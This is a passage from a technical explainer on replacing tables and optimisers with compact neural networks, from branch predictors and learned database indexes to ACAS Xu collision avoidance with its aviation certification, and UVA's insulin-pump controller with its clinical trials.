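The perceptron keeps learning while the program runs. Suppose the weights are $w_0=1$, $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-2$, and the program took both of the last two branches. Then $y=1+3-2=2$, so the prediction is "taken". If the program doesn't take the branch, the processor changes each weight by one in the direction that lowers $y$, to 0, 2 and −3. With the same history, $y$ is now −1, and the prediction changes to "not taken". The processor also adjusts the weights after a correct prediction if $y$ was close to zero. Since every input is +1 or −1,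 the circuit only has to add and subtract.

In simulations with 4 KB of memory, the perceptrons mispredicted 6.89% of branches, against about 7.7% for gshare, a leading table-based predictor. The perceptrons did better because they used a history of 28 branches, while gshare worked best with eight. When Jiménez and Lin gave both predictors 512 KB and limited both to a history of 18 branches, gshare did better, mispredicting 4.83% against 5.35%. Unlike a table, which can learn any pattern, a perceptron can't learn one such as "taken if exactly one of the last two branches was taken", because no set of weights produces it.

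Jiménez and Lin also found the perceptrons easy to interpret. A large positive weight means the branch usually goes the same way as the earlier branch that weight corresponds to, and a weight near zero means the earlier branch hardly matters. Here a memory limit led to a network that is easier to read than the table it replaced.

A processor's wrong guess usually loses only time, but it can also expose secret data. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, cause wrong guesses and then recover secrets from traces that the discarded work leaves in the memory cache. An engineer who relies on a fallback should check for side effects like these, as well as checking that the final answer is right.

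Later research designs spread the weights over several small tables, each indexed by a different summary of the branch history. Chipmakers disclose few details of their current predictors, so it is hard to say how widely they use perceptrons.

### Learned database indexes

A database can check a network's answer against the stored data. A database index takes a key, such as a customer number, and finds the position of the matching record in a sorted list. The standard index is a B-tree, which narrows the search step by step through a tree of stored keys. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed predicting the position with a trained formula or network instead.

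Suppose five records have the keys 10, 20, 30, 35 and 50, in positions 1 to 5. The formula "divide the key by ten and round down" is right for four of them but gives position 3 for key 35, which is in position 4. The engineer runs the formula on every key once and records the worst error in each direction. Here the formula is never too high and at most one too low, so the software only has to check the predicted position and the next one. It compares the key at each position with the requested key, so a poor prediction makes the search longer but doesn't return the wrong record.

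The bound covers only the keys that were in the list when the engineer measured it. New records can shift the positions, so someone has to measure the errors again. The bound also doesn't fully cover searches for a missing key, such as when the software looks for the first record at or above 33 and no record has that key. Unless the formula always rises with the key, the software may have to widen such a search.

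The first attempt by Kraska and colleagues was far too slow. A small neural network over 200 million web-server records took 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, largely because of the software it ran in, while the B-tree took about 300 nanoseconds. They then wrote leaner code and arranged the models in two stages. A model at the top selects one of thousands of small models below it, each of which handles part of the list. The small models worked best as straight lines, which anyone can read. The table compares the fastest B-tree with two of the learned indexes:

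| Data | B-tree | 10,000 small models | 200,000 small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map locations | 13.11 MB, 265 ns | 0.15 MB, 98 ns | 3.05 MB, 86 ns |
| Web-server records | 12.98 MB, 260 ns | 0.15 MB, 222 ns | 3.05 MB, 126 ns |

The learned indexes gave weaker results on text keys, and several were slower than the B-tree. For data that is hard to predict, Kraska and colleagues set an error limit and use a B-tree in place of any small model that exceeds it. In the worst case, every small model exceeds the limit and the index becomes almost entirely B-trees.

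A search near the predicted position is cheap in memory but expensive on disk, where each wrong guess means reading another block of data. In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020), engineers avoided the problem in Google's Bigtable by fitting the data to the model. They trained a formula $f$ to estimate how many bytes come before a key $k$, and placed each record in block number

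$$\left\lfloor f(k)/\tau \right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is the intended block size. With blocks of 32,768 bytes, a record with an estimate of 70,000 goes into block 2. The software later finds it there with the same formula. The prediction can't be wrong, because it decided where the record went, and a bad formula only makes some blocks larger than others. In early tests, the average time to read one record fell by 36%. The tests used random keys, which are spread evenly and so suit a straight line, and real keys may give smaller gains.

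These guarantees make a learned index's errors harmless, but the extra work of keeping the model up to date has held back its use. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB*, Vashisth, Michaud and colleagues (2026) write that production systems still don't use learned indexes, nearly a decade after the idea appeared. They suggest that no learned index yet handles simultaneous updates and permanent storage as well as a B-tree, and that many prototypes are too complicated to maintain. Learned indexes also have trouble in RocksDB, a widely used database that collects new records in a small in-memory table. In their test, that table filled up about every 0.4 seconds. RocksDB then started an empty one, and the learned index had to begin again before it had adapted to the data. Vashisth and colleagues fixed this by keeping the index's structure from one table to the next.

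### Learned Bloom filters

Sometimes only one kind of error matters. A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item is on a list, such as a list of known phishing addresses. It sometimes reports that an item is on the list when it isn't, but it never misses one that is. A neural network can learn what phishing addresses look like and handle part of this test in less space, but it will miss some.

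Kraska and colleagues added a backup to ensure that the software catches every listed address. They ran the network on every address on the list and put the ones it missed into a small ordinary Bloom filter. When a new address arrives, the network scores it. If the score is high enough, the software reports a match; if not, it checks the backup filter.

This is close to a safety net, since in both cases engineers test the network on a complete list and store its failures. Here only a "no" can be a dangerous mistake, so the software can run the network before checking the store. In ACAS Xu any advisory could be wrong, so the software has to check the store first.

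Kraska and colleagues tried this on 1.7 million phishing addresses. An ordinary filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% takes 2.04 MB. Their network took only 0.026 MB, but it missed 55% of the addresses when they limited its false alarms to 0.5%. With a backup filter for those, the total was 1.31 MB, a saving of 36%. If the network raises false alarms at rate $a$ and the backup at rate $b$, the combined rate is

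$$a+(1-a)\,b = 0.005+0.995\times0.005\approx 0.01$$

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the network missed 76% of the addresses and the saving fell to 15%.

The guarantee that no listed address will be missed holds for any input, because the engineers tested the whole list, but the false-alarm rate holds only if future addresses resemble the harmless ones used for testing. Kraska and colleagues saved 60% of the memory when they used only random harmless addresses, and 21% when they used only harmless addresses that look like phishing pages. If the traffic changes after installation, false alarms could rise even though the software is the same.

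### Speech recognition on a phone

In 2019, Google replaced a much larger structure with a neural network and used none of these safeguards. Its speech recogniser had combined models of sounds, pronunciation and likely phrases into a search graph, a map of the word sequences a speaker might say, with a probability on each step. The software searched this graph for the most likely path. *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) reports that the graph took up almost 2 GB, too much for a phone, so the phone had to send the speech to a server. *A review of on-device fully neural end-to-end automatic speech recognition algorithms* (2020) also gives the size of these graphs as a main reason good recognisers were hard to run on devices.

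The replacement is a single network that turns sound directly into letters. The engineers cut it from 450 MB to 80 MB by storing its weights less precisely and making other savings. Schalkwyk reports that it was as accurate as the server version, and Google released it on all its Pixel phones for American English. *Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition for Mobile Devices* (2018), the research paper behind the release, found that a network of this kind could outperform a more conventional recogniser.

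The older system was only partly transparent, because Google had used neural networks in speech recognition since about 2012. The graph was the part an engineer could inspect, for example to see whether it contained a particular word. Smaller conventional recognisers had already run on phones, so the memory limit ruled out the full production graph rather than graphs in general.

Schalkwyk's announcement offers no guarantee about individual errors, and no check could have caught them all. Nobody can list every recording a phone might receive, and the old graph could not serve as a reference for the right answer because it made mistakes too. Releasing the network was still reasonable because the words appear on the screen as the user speaks, and the user can correct a wrong one before sending the message. The same network would need more protection if it transcribed drug doses or passed commands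 to a machine, where a wrong word could do harm before anyone noticed.

### Choosing a form of containment

1. Use a run-time check if the system can test an answer more cheaply than it can work one out, and can fall back on a trusted method in time. Measure the fallback at its slowest, since errors may come in clusters.
2. If no such check exists, store the exceptions, provided that engineers can list every input and have a reference for the right answer. Pack the store tightly, count it towards the system's size, and compare the total with a plain array and a decision diagram.
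3. Leave errors uncontained only if the worst single error is tolerable, or if someone will see it and correct it before it does harm. A low average error rate is not enough.
4. If none of these applies, keep the original logic, or give the network a smaller role.

ACAS Xu has no practical way to check its advisories in flight. Nobody can tell whether a turn was right until the aircraft have passed each other, and checking the advisory against the table would require storing the table on board. The errors still have to be contained, because one wrong turn could cause a collision. A stored list of exceptions works for a version that rounds its inputs and handles one intruder at a time, although a decision diagram does the same job in less space. For the full system, which needs the scores, engineers would first have to decide how large a score error they can accept, and then find out whether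 a list of the larger errors would fit in memory.

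## Seeking approval for a neural network on an aircraft

Engineers who have contained a network's errors still need a regulator's approval before the network can enter service. Nothing published by December 2026 shows that a regulator had approved a neural network for a safety function on a civil aircraft. In a paper for a conference that September, the European regulator EASA (2026) described AI assistance for aircrew as a use the industry was still exploring, and named no approved network. An approval for a single manufacturer's product could have gone unnoticed.

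### Whether collision-avoidance systems already use networks

Some accounts say that aircraft already use neural networks. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that ACAS X has been on commercial aircraft for years and that its onboard versions are "compressed using deep neural networks". The column gives no source for the claim about networks, and the other evidence suggests that the onboard versions use tables.

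The standards bodies RTCA (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) publish matching standards for ACAS Xa (DO-385 and ED-256) and ACAS Xu (DO-386 and ED-275). RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2018) gives the ACAS Xa algorithms in the Julia programming language. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020) describes the algorithms that track intruders and choose advisories. The public summaries of these two mention neither tables nor networks. However, Boniol and colleagues cite a standard from December 2020, the date of ED-275, for their tables' grids. Christensen and colleagues also describe the original implementations as tables, with software that blends the scores between grid points, and treat compression with networks as research.

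ACAS X has also probably not been in service for long. The FAA sets minimum standards for aircraft equipment in documents called technical standard orders, and manufacturers then apply for approval of their own products. The order for ACAS Xa, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020. In September 2023, *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), reported that the agency had received no applications under the order and granted no certifications. Products may have gained approval since then, but the order itself only set a standard. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* likewise added ACAS X to the international standards in 2022 without approving any product.

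Research papers may have caused the confusion. Bianco cites academic proofs about ACAS Xu networks as a sign of how carefully experts checked the system, but those proofs apply to prototypes, such as the 45 public networks. Bianco also calls the calculation behind the table machine learning, but it is dynamic programming, which computes scores from a model of how aircraft move and doesn't learn from examples.

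A manufacturer could still propose a network for ACAS Xa. RTCA allows departures from requirements that reflect one particular implementation, as long as the alternative performs equally well and works with other aircraft's equipment. Assuring the network's software would be harder than meeting the performance standard.

### Which wrong advisories count as most serious

The FAA classifies failures of ACAS Xa by how much harm they could do. According to Maggard, a missing or incorrect advisory is hazardous, the second most serious class, and a false alarm is major, the class below. An advisory that comes too late counts as missing. The network's disagreements with the table roughly match these classes:

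| Table's advisory | Network's advisory | Kind of failure | FAA class |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn | clear of conflict | missing advisory | hazardous |
| turn one way | turn the other way | incorrect advisory | hazardous |
| clear of conflict | turn | false alarm | major |

The match is only approximate, because the FAA wrote these classes for a system that advises climbs and descents. Even so, the match gives an assessor another reason to ask for errors to be reported by type. In the comparison by Boniol and colleagues, the public networks did worst where the table's entry was a turn, and errors there are the most likely to be hazardous.

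Because of this classification, the FAA requires level B software, one step above the level at which Christensen and colleagues consider standard methods sufficient for machine learning. But the FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than is normal for level B, because pilots can look out for other aircraft and controllers also keep aircraft apart. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board, so an applicant for ACAS Xu may not get the same allowance.

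### What EASA asks an applicant to show

The most detailed public guidance is the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning that EASA published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in service. A drone that acted on its own advisories with nobody able to intervene would probably fall outside this issue too, because EASA left "advanced automation" for later.

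EASA calls its method learning assurance. Ordinary aircraft development follows a V-shaped process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests. EASA's process is W-shaped. In the first half, engineers work down from requirements through data and training, then back up to a check of the trained network. In the second half, they convert the network into software for the aircraft and check it again in that form.

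The applicant starts with the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work. For ACAS Xu this would include limits on distance, angles and speeds. The domain can be narrower than the conditions the aircraft will meet, so an applicant could restrict a network to speeds for which a safety proof exists. The rest of the system must then handle everything outside those limits, and EASA wants the system to check in flight whether its inputs are inside them. The simplified horizontal system that Christensen and colleagues built has only one speed in its domain, so this check would reject almost every real encounter.

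Next the applicant has to show where the data came from, how accurate it is, and that it covers the whole domain in realistic proportions. One way to check coverage is to divide the input space into boxes and count the examples in each. Coverage is easy to show for a network that copies a table, because the table has an entry at every grid point.

The rules on separate data sets are harder to meet. EASA asks for one set for training, one for choosing between versions of the network, and one for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set should share no examples with the other two. Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for all three, since the network only has to memorise it. That is reasonable for a system that rounds its inputs, but the objective as worded has no exception for it. An applicant would have to get EASA's agreement or produce new test cases, for example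 by running the dynamic programming again on a finer grid.

The applicant also has to document the training. EASA wants reasons for the network's design and loss function, and evidence that training gives similar results when it starts from different random weights or uses slightly altered data. Christensen and colleagues got less consistent results from wide networks than from narrow ones, so an applicant has a reason to prefer a narrow network even if the best wide one is equally accurate.

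After training, the applicant tests the network against its requirements, then with noisy inputs and with inputs outside its domain. EASA considers formal verification promising but notes that current methods mostly cover small regions of the input space.

The applicant must repeat much of this work on the installed network, because converting the network for the aircraft's computer can change its behaviour. The computer may use less precise numbers or a different mathematical library. The applicant must set a tolerance for differences in output, then show that the installed network stays within that tolerance and meets its limits on memory and worst-case running time.

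EASA asks the applicant to identify who needs explanations, what they need to know and which methods will provide that information, but it doesn't expect anyone to read the network's weights. It concedes that learning assurance may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. The explanation methods it lists are mainly for networks that process images.

The system also has to indicate a confidence level for each output. For ACAS Xu, an obvious measure is the gap between the best two scores. But the asymmetric loss Julian and colleagues used widens that gap, so it could indicate more confidence than the table's scores justify.

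### Putting a number on generalisation

A network generalises if it performs as well on new inputs as it did in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between the error in operation and the error on the training data:

$$G=\left|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}\right|$$

Objective LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on this gap. Such a limit comes with a probability, because an unlucky choice of training examples could give a misleading result. One standard formula says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

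$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit.

The result for ACAS Xu is poor. Divide the table's 120 million states among 45 networks, and each has about 2.67 million examples. Suppose $d$ equals the 10,850 weights and constants in one of the small networks. This is generous, because networks with several layers usually have a higher VC dimension than that. With $\delta$ at 1%, the formula gives

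$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}850\times\ln(492)+4.6}{2{,}670{,}000}}\approx 0.16$$

Under this formula, a network that got 2% of its training states wrong could therefore get up to 18% wrong in operation. To reduce the limit to one percentage point, each network would need about 1.35 billion examples, 500 times as many as the table supplies. The formula also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the states the aircraft will meet, but they come from a regular grid. EASA acknowledges that limits of this kind are often too loose for neural networks.

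A large test set gives a much tighter limit, regardless of the network's size. With a million independent test states, another standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, puts the true error within 0.2 percentage points of the measured error, with 99% probability. But this limits only the average error, so it can't show that the network is right in a particular dangerous encounter, and it holds only if the test states resemble real traffic.

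### What a table, a network and a safety net would each submit

Two more objectives concern checks against requirements. LM-10 covers the trained network and IMP-11 covers the installed one. None of the three objectives applies to a plain table, since nobody trained it, so its column shows the equivalent evidence:

| Objective | Table | Network alone | Network with a safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
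| LM-04: limit the generalisation gap | An explanation of how the software rounds or blends between entries | A statistical limit on the average error | A comparison of every grid point that finds no errors in the combined system, and an explanation of the rounding |
| LM-10: check the trained network against its requirements | A comparison of every entry with its source | Tests of every requirement, proofs where possible, and a reason for accepting each known failure | The full comparison, with a list of the network's failures and evidence that the store holds them all |
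| IMP-11: check the installed network against its requirements | Tests on the aircraft's computer, and a check that the stored table is intact | The tests for LM-10, repeated on the aircraft's computer with its sensor connections | The full comparison, repeated with the installed code, and tests of the rounding and the search |

For the drone with six grid points, the LM-10 evidence would consist of six comparisons. The network fails two of them, at 2.5 km on either side. An applicant using the network alone would have to argue that turning away from an intruder slightly early is acceptable, while one with a safety net would only need to show that the store contains the two failing states.

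Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets all three objectives by design, however badly the network performs. EASA hasn't confirmed this, and the claim can be disputed for each objective.

For LM-04, the paper claims that the generalisation gap is exactly zero. This is true only if the task is to match the table at the nearest grid point, because the full comparison doesn't measure the errors caused by rounding to that point.

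LM-10 applies to the trained network without its store. The networks alone give some wrong advisories, so they fail a requirement to match the table everywhere. EASA lets applicants justify discrepancies, and a complete list of corrected errors is a strong justification. But an applicant should settle with EASA whether it will accept that justification before relying on it.

For IMP-11, EASA expects tests first on the aircraft's own computer and then with representative connections to its sensors. Christensen and colleagues report running times only for a workstation. Repeating the vertical comparison on a computer 100 times slower would take about two days, which is manageable. The full-scale system would take far longer.

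The table's accuracy also needs evidence. EASA has two extra objectives for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of a more detailed model. The applicant has to state how accurate the detailed model is and account for the uncertainty the approximation adds. EASA had engineering simulations in mind, so it is unclear whether a network that copies a table would count. If it did, the applicant couldn't assume the table was right, and would have to explain cases where the table breaks a stated safety property.

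### Drafts, guidance and binding rules

No aviation rule specific to machine learning was in force in Europe or the United States at the latest date for which the status of these documents is known:

| Document | What it is | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Draft specifications, with ways to comply | Published for comment in November 2025 |
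| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| EASA's second proposal | Draft changes for each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Still a draft in October 2026 |
| FAA roadmap on AI safety | Plan | Published July 2024 |

EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, and warns that following it doesn't guarantee approval. But EASA can refer to it in the documents that set out its expectations for a particular project, so it can already affect an applicant.

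NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards formal rules. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency gave the industry three months to comment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the generic proposal covers the same two levels of AI as Issue 02, assistance and teamwork, and that the second proposal is meant to add those requirements to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

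The second proposal matters more to an applicant because it leads to binding law. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations that EASA intends to change, including those on aircraft airworthiness and drone operation. EASA's new specifications won't be part of those regulations until the EU amends them.

Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to advanced automation, where a person may be far away or not involved. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper in its current plan. The formal proposals started from Issue 02, so settled rules for autonomous drones will probably come later than rules for systems that advise a pilot.

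The draft also renumbers the objectives and, according to Christensen and colleagues, splits LM-04 into a limit that the applicant estimates in advance and a limit that the applicant confirms by testing. They argue that a full comparison meets the second objective, but accept that current theory can't give a useful advance limit for large networks. A safety net would therefore leave the first objective unmet.

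A joint group from EUROCAE and SAE, a US-based standards body, is writing a standard called ARP6983/ED-324, which some papers call AS6983. Christensen and colleagues describe a 2022 study that tried to argue compliance with it, setting out the full case for an ACAS Xu network with a safety net and linking each claim to its evidence. An industry standard doesn't bind anyone by itself. Regulators first have to accept it as a way to comply, as the FAA did with DO-178C.

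The FAA's roadmap sets out plans for assuring AI, but it isn't an accepted way to show compliance. An applicant in the United States can still use DO-178C, with the problems of traceability and coverage described earlier, or propose another method and persuade the FAA to accept it.

### How the work of showing safety changed

In 2021 EASA proposed moving the focus of assurance to the data, the learning and the checks on both, as Aviation Today (2021) reported. For a collision-avoidance table, the alternatives are to certify a bigger computer or to put a network on the existing one:

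| What needs evidence | Full table on a bigger computer | Network on the existing computer |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Certify the new computer | Little new work, if the computer is fast enough |
| Original scores | Justify the model and the penalties behind them | The same, because the network copies them |
| Data | Compare every stored entry with its source | The same, and justify the training and test sets |
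| Training | None | Justify the design, the loss function and the settings, and show that the results are repeatable |
| Inputs between grid points | Justify the rounding or blending | Limit the error, prove properties, or round the inputs |
| Installed software | Test the lookup code and confirm that the table is intact | Test the code and show that conversion hasn't changed the advisories |
| Use in service | Report and fix problems | The same, and monitor the inputs and the network's confidence |
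| Updates | Check the new table | Check the new table, retrain, and repeat most of the evidence |

The applicant has less hardware work to do, but only if the network runs on an ordinary processor. EASA says graphics processors need guidance that nobody has written yet. The rest of the work stays the same or grows. Issue 02 has 46 objectives for requirements, data, learning and installation, although EASA adjusts them to the risk. The applicant also has to follow the usual software process for the code that runs the network.

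The saving on hardware may also be temporary. If the manufacturer later moves an approved network to a new computer, EASA would let it reuse most of the evidence on data and training, but the manufacturer would have to repeat the work on installation.

Copying a table is one of the easier cases for learning assurance, because the table is a complete list of right answers. An applicant with a network that recognises runways from camera images has no such list, and so has to argue that a sample of images represents everything the camera might record.

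For a system that needs only advisories, a decision diagram needs no evidence about training or generalisation, because nobody trains it. Issue 02 applies only to machine learning, so it wouldn't cover the diagram. The applicant would still have to assure the generated code under DO-178C, either by checking the code or by showing that the program that generates it is reliable. Boniol and colleagues' full comparison with the tables would be a large part of that evidence.

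## Replacing an optimising controller in an insulin pump

There is no public record of an aviation regulator approving a collision-avoidance network, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let two neural networks set insulin doses for people in clinical trials. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system reads a glucose sensor and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. The system cannot remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, and too much can make someone lose consciousness within hours, while too little leaves glucose high, which does damage over years.

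Researchers at the University of Virginia had a controller that works out each insulin dose by optimisation. They trained neural networks to imitate it so that a network could work out the doses on the small chip inside a pump.

### How the optimiser chooses a dose

Engineers call the method model predictive control. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, describe UVA's version, which repeats four steps every five minutes:

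1. A filter estimates the state of the body from recent readings and doses. The state includes glucose, the insulin on its way from the skin to where it acts, and any unexplained rise in glucose, such as one from a meal.
2. A model predicts how glucose would respond to a planned series of doses.
3. A program called a solver adjusts the plan until its total cost is as low as possible.
4. The pump delivers the first dose, and the system discards the rest of the plan.

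The cost of each step in the plan is

$$Q\,(y-r)^2+\kappa\,\eta^2+\lambda\,u^2$$

The first term penalises differences between predicted glucose $y$ and a path $r$ back to the target of 120 mg/dL. The second penalises $\eta$, the amount by which the prediction falls below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose. The third penalises large doses $u$. The weight $Q$ shrinks while earlier insulin is still active, and $\lambda$ shrinks when glucose is rising fast, so the controller gives large doses early in a meal and smaller ones later. The plan must also keep delivery between zero and 1,000 milliunits (mU, thousandths of a unit) a minute, and change the rate by no more than 50 mU a minute from one step to the next.

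The problem has 48 unknowns. If each step has two of them, a dose and a low-glucose term, the plan covers 24 steps, or two hours.

A one-step example with made-up numbers shows the principle. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL and the dose can be anything from zero to one unit. With current glucose $G$, the controller minimises

$$(G-30u-120)^2+900u^2$$

At 150 mg/dL, the objective function is 900 for either no insulin or a full unit, and reaches its minimum of 450 at half a unit. In general, the best dose is $(G-120)/60$ units, unless that breaks a limit.

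An engineer can read every term in the optimiser's calculation and see the glucose levels it predicted. A network trained to give only the dose does not provide these predictions. Engineers can partly recover them by saving the inputs and later running the optimiser on the saved inputs, using a bigger computer.

### Why precomputed answers also outgrow the pump

The pump can run the one-step controller without a solver because three rules give every dose: no insulin below 120 mg/dL, $(G-120)/60$ units from 120 to 180, and one unit above that. Karg and Lucia (2018) explain in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* that the same approach works for any controller with a linear model, quadratic costs and linear limits. The possible states divide into regions, each with its own linear formula. The device stores the regions and formulas,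 finds the region containing the current state, and applies that region's formula.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the plan and the number of limits. Each limit either restricts the best plan or doesn't, and each combination may need its own formula. The one-step controller has two limits and therefore four combinations, one of which is impossible because the dose can't be at both limits at once. UVA's problem has 120 limits, which allow $2^{120}$ combinations, or about $10^{36}$. Most of these can't occur, but Castillo and colleagues write that the number of regions often becomes too large for a small device's memory.

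A plain grid has the growth problem described earlier for ACAS Xu. UVA's controller uses eight inputs, so a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion entries.

ReLU networks suit this task because they also divide their inputs into regions with a linear formula in each. Two units reproduce the one-step controller exactly:

$$u=\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{G-120}{60}\right)-\max\!\left(0,\tfrac{G-180}{60}\right)$$

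Karg and Lucia show that deeper networks can produce many more regions with little extra memory. In a network with two inputs and ten units per layer, another layer adds 110 stored numbers and can multiply the number of regions by 25. But the network can't place all those regions independently. Their construction for an exact copy needs a layer for every region of the functions it combines, so it can become enormous too. The large savings come from accepting an approximation. UVA's controller would need an approximation anyway, because the weights in its objective change with the patient's state and the exact result assumes fixed weights.

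### Training on simulated patients

Castillo and colleagues connected the optimiser to a simulator with 100 virtual patients and ran 4.5 million days of meals, exercise and insulin. With a dose every five minutes, this produced about 1.3 billion examples, each pairing a state with the optimiser's dose.

Most of the examples were nearly the same, because ordinary states occur far more often than rare ones. A network trained on all of them learns the ordinary states well but may do badly on the rare ones. A low average error would hide this, just as a low policy error can hide wrong turns in ACAS Xu.

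The team therefore filtered the data with a program that kept an example only if it differed enough from every example already kept. At first the program compared only the patient's state. The team then counted differences in dose as well, so the program kept more examples where a small change in state changes the dose a lot.

To measure what the filtering lost, they compared the optimiser's dose for each original state with its dose for the nearest state that the program kept. These are the results for one choice of spacing, in what appear to be milliunits per minute:

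| Weight on dose differences | States kept | Average difference in dose | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 million | 2.98 | 314.81 |
| 0.0001 | 57.7 million | 1.79 | 28.59 |
| 0.0025 | 74.9 million | 0.47 | 6.68 |
| 0.01 | 83.3 million | 0.28 | 3.26 |

Without the penalty, the doses for two states that counted as neighbours could differ by about 1.6 units over five minutes. With the highest penalty, the largest difference was about a hundredth of that, and the data set was only 57% bigger.

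The filtered data could serve as a lookup table. The largest dataset listed has 83.3 million states, and storing eight inputs and a dose for each would take about 3 GB, while UVA's network takes up 41 kB. The two may not be equally accurate, though, because the figures above describe only the data.

Training on filtered data made the network about four times as accurate as training on everything. Castillo and colleagues also argue that the simulations covered nearly everything the controller could meet, because by the end the program was rejecting most examples. This argument is weaker at finer spacings. At the widest spacing the program rejected 98% of examples from the last 50 simulations, but at the finest it rejected only 76%, so nearly a quarter were still new. The simulator also can't produce states outside its assumptions, such as those caused by a sensor fault that nobody programmed.

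The paper recommends testing the network on data with finer spacing than the training data and a higher penalty for dose differences, so that the test concentrates on sensitive states. Its own test set had the finer spacing but no penalty.

The optimiser predicts that an unexplained rise in glucose will continue if glucose is climbing faster than a threshold rate, and will fade otherwise. The dose can therefore jump at the threshold. This may be hard to copy, because a ReLU network can only approximate a jump, as with the abrupt penalty in the ACAS Xu table. Engineers could train a separate network for each side of the threshold.

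Chen, Paoletti and colleagues copied less of the original controller in an earlier study, *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020). They gave the optimiser the simulated patient's true state during training and taught a network to reach the same doses from sensor measurements alone. In simulation, the network did better than an optimiser that had to estimate the state. UVA's approach is easier to check because it keeps the filter as ordinary code and there is a reference answer for every input the network receives.

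### Whether a pump needs the network

The network clearly needs less memory than an ordinary solver. Castillo and colleagues calculate that an ordinary solver has to work with a 168-by-168 matrix, which takes 110 kB of working memory at four bytes per number. The network needs about 1 kB of working memory, plus 41 kB for its weights.

Studies differ on how much faster the network is. Castillo and colleagues found that the optimiser took 180 times as long as the network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the optimiser took 8.3 milliseconds per dose and the first network tested on people took 1.4, a sixfold difference. Differences in the code, the computer or the network may explain why the ratios differ.

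The solver is fast enough for an insulin pump. The controller has five minutes to choose each dose, and even a chip a thousand times slower would finish in about eight seconds. Energy is a better reason for using a network. A network does the same short calculation for every dose, whereas a solver repeats its calculation until the answer is good enough, and the number of repeats varies, which makes battery life hard to predict.

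The claim that a pump can't run predictive control at all is less certain. Chen and colleagues call online optimisation infeasible for such devices, but Karg and Lucia cite specially written solvers that run on low-cost microcontrollers. Pumps on sale already run automated controllers. According to the FDA's clearance letter for the Omnipod 5, its algorithm runs on the pod, the disposable part that the patient wears. *The CRUMB study*, a 2026 trial in adolescents, describes the controller in a Tandem pump as model predictive control. These controllers may be much simpler than UVA's, so they don't prove that UVA's optimiser would fit, but they are a reason to try a compact solver before concluding that only a network will fit.

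Rodrigues and colleagues report a much larger memory saving for a later, miniature network, which takes 11 kB of storage against about 3,500 kB for "the previous version". This 300-fold reduction is probably relative to an earlier network rather than the optimiser, although they also write that the miniature network replaces the optimiser. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, describes a "new smaller network version" of UVA's AIDANET system, which implies that the old version also used a network.

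### What the trials found

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at UVA published the first human trial in 2024. Fifteen adults each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, using the network in one and the optimiser in the other, in random order. In the second trial, reported in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent seven days on the miniature network and seven on their usual treatment.

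| | 2024: network | 2024: optimiser | 2025: miniature network | 2025: usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Average glucose, mg/dL | 130.0 | 132.3 | 161.3 | 168.0 |

The 2024 trial is the better test of the copy. Besides comparing glucose levels, the team ran both algorithms on identical inputs and compared the doses. These differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, or about 0.003 units per five-minute dose. An assessor can judge the copying better from this average than from the glucose results, because meals and activity also affect glucose, but the average doesn't show how large the biggest difference was.

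The 2025 trial compared the network with usual treatment, not with the optimiser. Usual treatment meant commercial systems that rely on users to report their meals, while the network mostly worked without reports. Getting similar results with less effort from the user would be a benefit. But the gain in time in range, 3.1 percentage points or about 45 minutes a day, could be chance. On usual treatment, time in range varied between people with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so an average over six people is uncertain by about six points. Time below 70 mg/dL rose from about 13 to 23 minutes a day, which could also be chance.

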